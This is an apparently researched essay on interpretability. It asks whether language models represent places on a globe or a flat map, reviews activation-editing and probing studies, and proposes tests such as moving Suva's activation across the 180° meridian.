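A model's mistakes may be more informative than its correct answers. Where a model blurs land several degrees out to sea, its answers at nearby coordinates evidently influence one another or share a cause. A researcher could check whether the blur around eastern Siberia continues smoothly from 179° E to 179° W. A break there would suggest that the model treats the two longitudes as far apart. But the break might only reflect how the model reads numbers, since "179° E" and "179° W" differ in a single letter while "179° E" and "180°" differ in their digits. Asking about the same spots by name or by distance from a known town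 would help separate the two explanations.

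## Does the model use a globe when it answers questions about places?

A shape in a model's activations may have no effect on its answers. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Neurons differ slightly in colour, and one could pair them with things in the world so that the differences in colour matched some relation among those things. But no process in the brain responds to the colour of neurons, so the match would explain nothing about behaviour.

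Williams sets two conditions for saying that a model uses such a match. Later layers must respond to the relations between activations, and the model must do better at its task when those relations fit the world more closely. The second condition is harder to establish, since activations might resemble the Earth only because they reflect how often words occur together in text, and those patterns also resemble the Earth. Williams suggests separately strengthening the activations' resemblance to the Earth and their resemblance to the word patterns, to see which improves the answers more.

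Language models contain some information that they don't use. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, edited vectors that encode verb bias, a verb's tendency to appear in one sentence structure rather than another. The edits shifted which structures the model favoured. The same vectors also contained an error signal, but it had no such effect.

### Moving Suva across the 180° meridian

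A researcher can test whether a model uses a globe by changing the activation at a place's name, running the remaining layers and seeing how the answers change. For example, an edit could move Suva 20° east at the same latitude, across the 180° meridian, to a point among the Cook Islands. The table gives the distances that a globe and a flat map each predict before and after this edit.

| Distance to | Globe (km) | Flat map (degrees) |
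|---|---|---|
| Brisbane | 2,800 → 4,740 | 27 → 46 |
| Honolulu | 5,090 → 4,400 | 339 → 358 |
| Los Angeles | 8,860 → 7,400 | 301 → 321 |

Brisbane gets further from the edited place on both the globe and the flat map, so its distance can't show which one the model uses. Honolulu and Los Angeles get closer on the globe and further away on the flat map. The direction to Honolulu changes from north-north-east to almost due north on the globe, while on the flat map Honolulu stays far to the west. If the researcher asks for the nearest country, the answer on the globe should be the Cook Islands. On the flat map, the edited place is at 198° E, beyond the right-hand edge.

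A model with a flat map could still pass this test if its later layers applied a spherical formula, which would treat 198° E and 162° W as the same longitude. A second edit avoids this problem because the same change to the activations would move every place in the same direction on a flat map, but not on a globe. Adding 0.175 to the globe coordinate y moves Accra about 10° east, into Cameroon, but moves Suva about 10° west, almost exactly to Port Vila in Vanuatu.

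If the model uses a flat map, the edit that moves Accra to Cameroon would move Suva to 188° E. Its answers about Suva should then shift towards Samoa, which is near that longitude, if later layers wrap longitude around, or to no sensible place if they don't. If the model uses a globe, its answers should shift towards Vanuatu instead.

A tube would give the same result as a globe, so a full test also needs an edit near a pole. Moving Tromsø steadily north should take it over the pole and down towards Alaska on a globe, but off the end on a tube.

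### Chen and colleagues' edits

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tested whether two small models, DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion), use the locations of cities. They first averaged the activations for each country's cities and compared the distances between these averages with the real distances between countries. Kendall's τ averaged about 0.2, which means that about 60% of pairs of distances were in the right order. The correlation was statistically significant for only 5 of 20 countries, and the researchers say that these findings are not very robust.

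Chen and colleagues then trained probes for latitude and longitude in two ways. One minimised the squared error in degrees, and the other minimised the great-circle distance between the predicted and true positions. The second gave a tidier map, with China and Japan clearly apart, and they took this as evidence that the models encode the geometry of the Earth. But the spherical formula was part of the probe's training, so the tidier map may only mean that the second method trains probes better.

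They used the probe's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the activation alters the probe's error fastest, to push a city's activation step by step towards its true location or away from it. They gave GPT-Neo prompts with a city's name followed by "is located in the country of", edited the activation at the last token of the name at layer 12, and checked the model's next word. The table gives the changes after 80 steps. A logit is the raw score from which a model calculates a word's probability.

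| Edit | Accuracy | Right country in top five | Logit of right country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the true location | +0.0018 | +0.0035 | +0.0118 |
| Away from the true location | −0.4959 | −0.6984 | −9.25 |

Pushing the activations away from the true locations cut accuracy to nearly zero, so the edits clearly affected something the model depends on. Correcting the locations barely helped. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the model was already close to its best, but it was getting only about half the countries right, so it had plenty of room to improve.

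The damage is hard to interpret because edits that increase the probe's error have no natural stopping point. With a linear probe and squared error, each step makes the next one larger. After 80 steps, the activation may be unlike any the model normally produces, and a large enough edit in any direction would ruin the answer. Chen and colleagues compared their edits with random ones only in a separate experiment, where a classifier they had trained predicted the country from the model's last layer. Random edits had no effect in that experiment.

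The edits may also have changed information about countries instead of positions. Barenholtz found that a coordinate probe on static word embeddings depends heavily on country names. Removing the embedding directions associated with country names lowered the R² for latitude by 0.095, from 0.47, about three times the loss from removing matched random words. Removing words for compass directions lowered it no more than removing random words. If the probes for GPT-Neo relied on similar information, pushing an activation along their gradients would have directly changed its information about the country, which the prompt asked for.

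Williams also objects that Chen and colleagues did not edit a rival structure, such as one based on co-occurrence, to see whether it mattered more. Another objection is that they scored the answers against the facts. Both models had been trained only to predict text, so Williams would measure success by how probable the answer is.

### From Tokyo to Buenos Aires

In one edit, Chen and colleagues pushed Tokyo's activation towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores rose for Argentina and Brazil and fell for Japan, China and South Korea, though not by enough to change its top answer. This shift towards the intended part of the world is a more specific result than a loss of accuracy. But it doesn't show whether the model uses a sphere or a flat map, because Buenos Aires is far from Tokyo on both.

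A closer look at the same edit might have shown whether the model used a globe or a flat map. Suppose the activations formed a globe and the probe read latitude from z and longitude from y, as the best linear rule does for evenly spread places. The edit would then change y and z but leave x at Tokyo's value of −0.62. When the probe's output matched Buenos Aires, the edited position on the globe would be about 34° S, 145° W, in the South Pacific. That point is about 3,600 km from Auckland and 7,700 km from Buenos Aires, so the edit should boost New Zealand more than Argentina if the model uses a globe, and Argentina more if it uses a flat map. Chen and colleagues describe the changes only for South American and Asian countries.

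They also compared edits based on the two kinds of probe. In DeBERTa-v2, edits based on the probe trained on great-circle distance raised the classifier's accuracy by 0.025 more than edits based on the other probe. In GPT-Neo, the gains were similar. They conclude that the models represent the Earth's real geometry. However, the two probes also differ in which errors they penalise most and how large their gradients are, and either difference could explain the larger gain in DeBERTa-v2.

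### Edits to latitude and longitude in larger models

*Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) found directions in Llama 2 13B's activations that predict numeric properties, including longitude. The researchers moved the activations for 100 held-out entities along these directions in 80 steps and asked the model for the property's value at each step. For longitude, the rank correlation between the size of the edit and the model's answer was 0.55, compared with 0.84 for birth years. Edits aimed at one property also changed answers about others, with an average correlation of 0.58, so the effect on longitude was no stronger than a typical side effect.

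A globe could explain the weak result. If the model used one, pushing activations along a single direction would move places near Greenwich east and places in the Pacific west, so the average over all places would be low. But the correlation for population was only 0.65, and population doesn't wrap around, so a low average can have other causes. Heinzerling and Inui mention that longitude wraps at 180° but report only the average. Splitting the places by longitude would be a simple version of the test with Accra and Suva.

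In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 3 8B questions such as whether one place is further north than another. Latitude was easy to read from the model's activations, with an R² above 0.8. But editing the activations along the main latitude direction changed the answers only slightly more often than editing them along a random direction. Similar edits for years of birth and death had a clear effect. The model was also poor at comparing latitudes, with 56% accuracy on the best prompt, so it may have made little use of latitude that the edit could disrupt. Even a strong effect would not have shown whether the model uses a globe or a flat map, since latitude could be part of either.

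### Newer edits

Several studies from 2026 edit geographical facts by swapping categories. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, gave Gemma-3-4B a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Replacing "Texas" with "California" in the activation at "Dallas" changed the answer from Austin (92% probability) to Sacramento (89%). The model evidently works out the state first, then the capital. It doesn't need a map for that, and it could answer many questions about places the same way.

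The choice of layer can also decide whether an edit works. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, asked Qwen-2.5-3B which continent a country is in and edited a direction that distinguishes one country from another. The direction could be read in early layers, but editing it affected later processing only at deeper layers. In a related test with two countries in each prompt, such edits didn't work across any sustained range of layers in Llama. A failed edit at one layer is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use a globe. Wei and colleagues also compared each edit with eight random edits of the same length, a control that Chen and colleagues' next-word test lacked.

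Editing a model's internal representations can change its answers about spatial position, at least in small imagined scenes. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), edits to the positions of objects in a three-dimensional subspace produced the intended answer in 446 of 600 cases. They worked in all 300 cases for "above", "below" and "left", but in only 5 of 100 for "behind". In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), probes on spatial reasoning tasks reached an R² of at most 0.40. Swapping activations in the middle layers shifted the answers, but the paper describes the spatial information as "weakly integrated into decision-making".

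*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* probably has the best existing method for the Suva test. The method fits a curve or surface to the activations and moves along it, which changes the model's outputs more naturally than moving in a straight line. A researcher could use it to follow a surface fitted to places across the Pacific, but would also need to fit a surface with a gap there and compare the two.

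As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have moved a place across the 180° meridian in this way. The other experiments on whether models use such representations are less direct. Gurnee and Tegmark only switched space neurons off, and Tiblias and colleagues added noise only to dates and times.

### Distances and bearings

Some models answer questions about the Earth's geometry almost perfectly. In *GPSBench*, GPT-5.1 scored 99.9% on both distances and bearings between pairs of coordinates, where the score is 100% minus the average percentage error. Flat geometry could not produce such accurate distances. For example, Tokyo and Los Angeles are 8,815 km apart, but a flat calculation that adjusts the length of a degree of longitude for latitude gives about 9,310 km across the Pacific, or about 23,500 km the other way.

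However, the prompts supplied the coordinates, so GPT-5.1 needed only a standard formula such as the haversine formula:

d = 2R arcsin √(sin²(Δlat/2) + cos(lat₁)cos(lat₂)sin²(Δlon/2)),

where R is the Earth's radius. The formula takes latitude and longitude as inputs and gives the right distance across the 180° meridian without any special treatment. A model could therefore store places on a flat map and still calculate distances on a sphere.

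Models did worse at finding a point partway along a great circle. GPT-5.1 scored 71.4%, and the average for all 14 models was below 25%. Mistakes on this task could show whether a model treats coordinates as points on a flat map. For example, the midpoint between Tokyo and Los Angeles is south of the Aleutian Islands, at about 48° N, 169° W, but averaging the two cities' coordinates gives a point in Tunisia. *GPSBench* does not report separate scores for routes that cross the Pacific.

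Questions that give only place names depend more on what the model has learned about the places. Models tended to wrongly put Toronto north of Portland, Oregon, apparently because they relied on Canada being north of the United States instead of on a map. But Portland is only about 200 km further north than Toronto, so an imprecise map or globe could produce the same mistake. Adding the coordinates to the prompt raised accuracy on questions of this kind from 70% to 100%.

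The benchmark's questions about directions between named cities also can't show whether a model uses a globe or a flat map, because both cities are always on the same continent and at most 3,000 km apart. Only 2.7% of the locations are in Oceania, and none are in polar regions or at sea.

A better question is which way a plane sets out on the shortest route from Tromsø to Utqiaġvik in Alaska. The answer is almost due north, although Utqiaġvik is far to the west on a latitude–longitude chart. But a model could also get this right by recalling a description of polar flights, or by recalling both sets of coordinates and applying a formula.

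The coordinates wouldn't have to be precise. When *GPSBench* gave models a city's name and latitude and asked for its longitude, only 8.3% of the answers were within 0.1°. But an error of one degree in Los Angeles's longitude would change its distance from Tokyo by less than 1%. Some models recall coordinates much better than their activations would suggest, as gpt-oss-120b did with the coordinates of stars.
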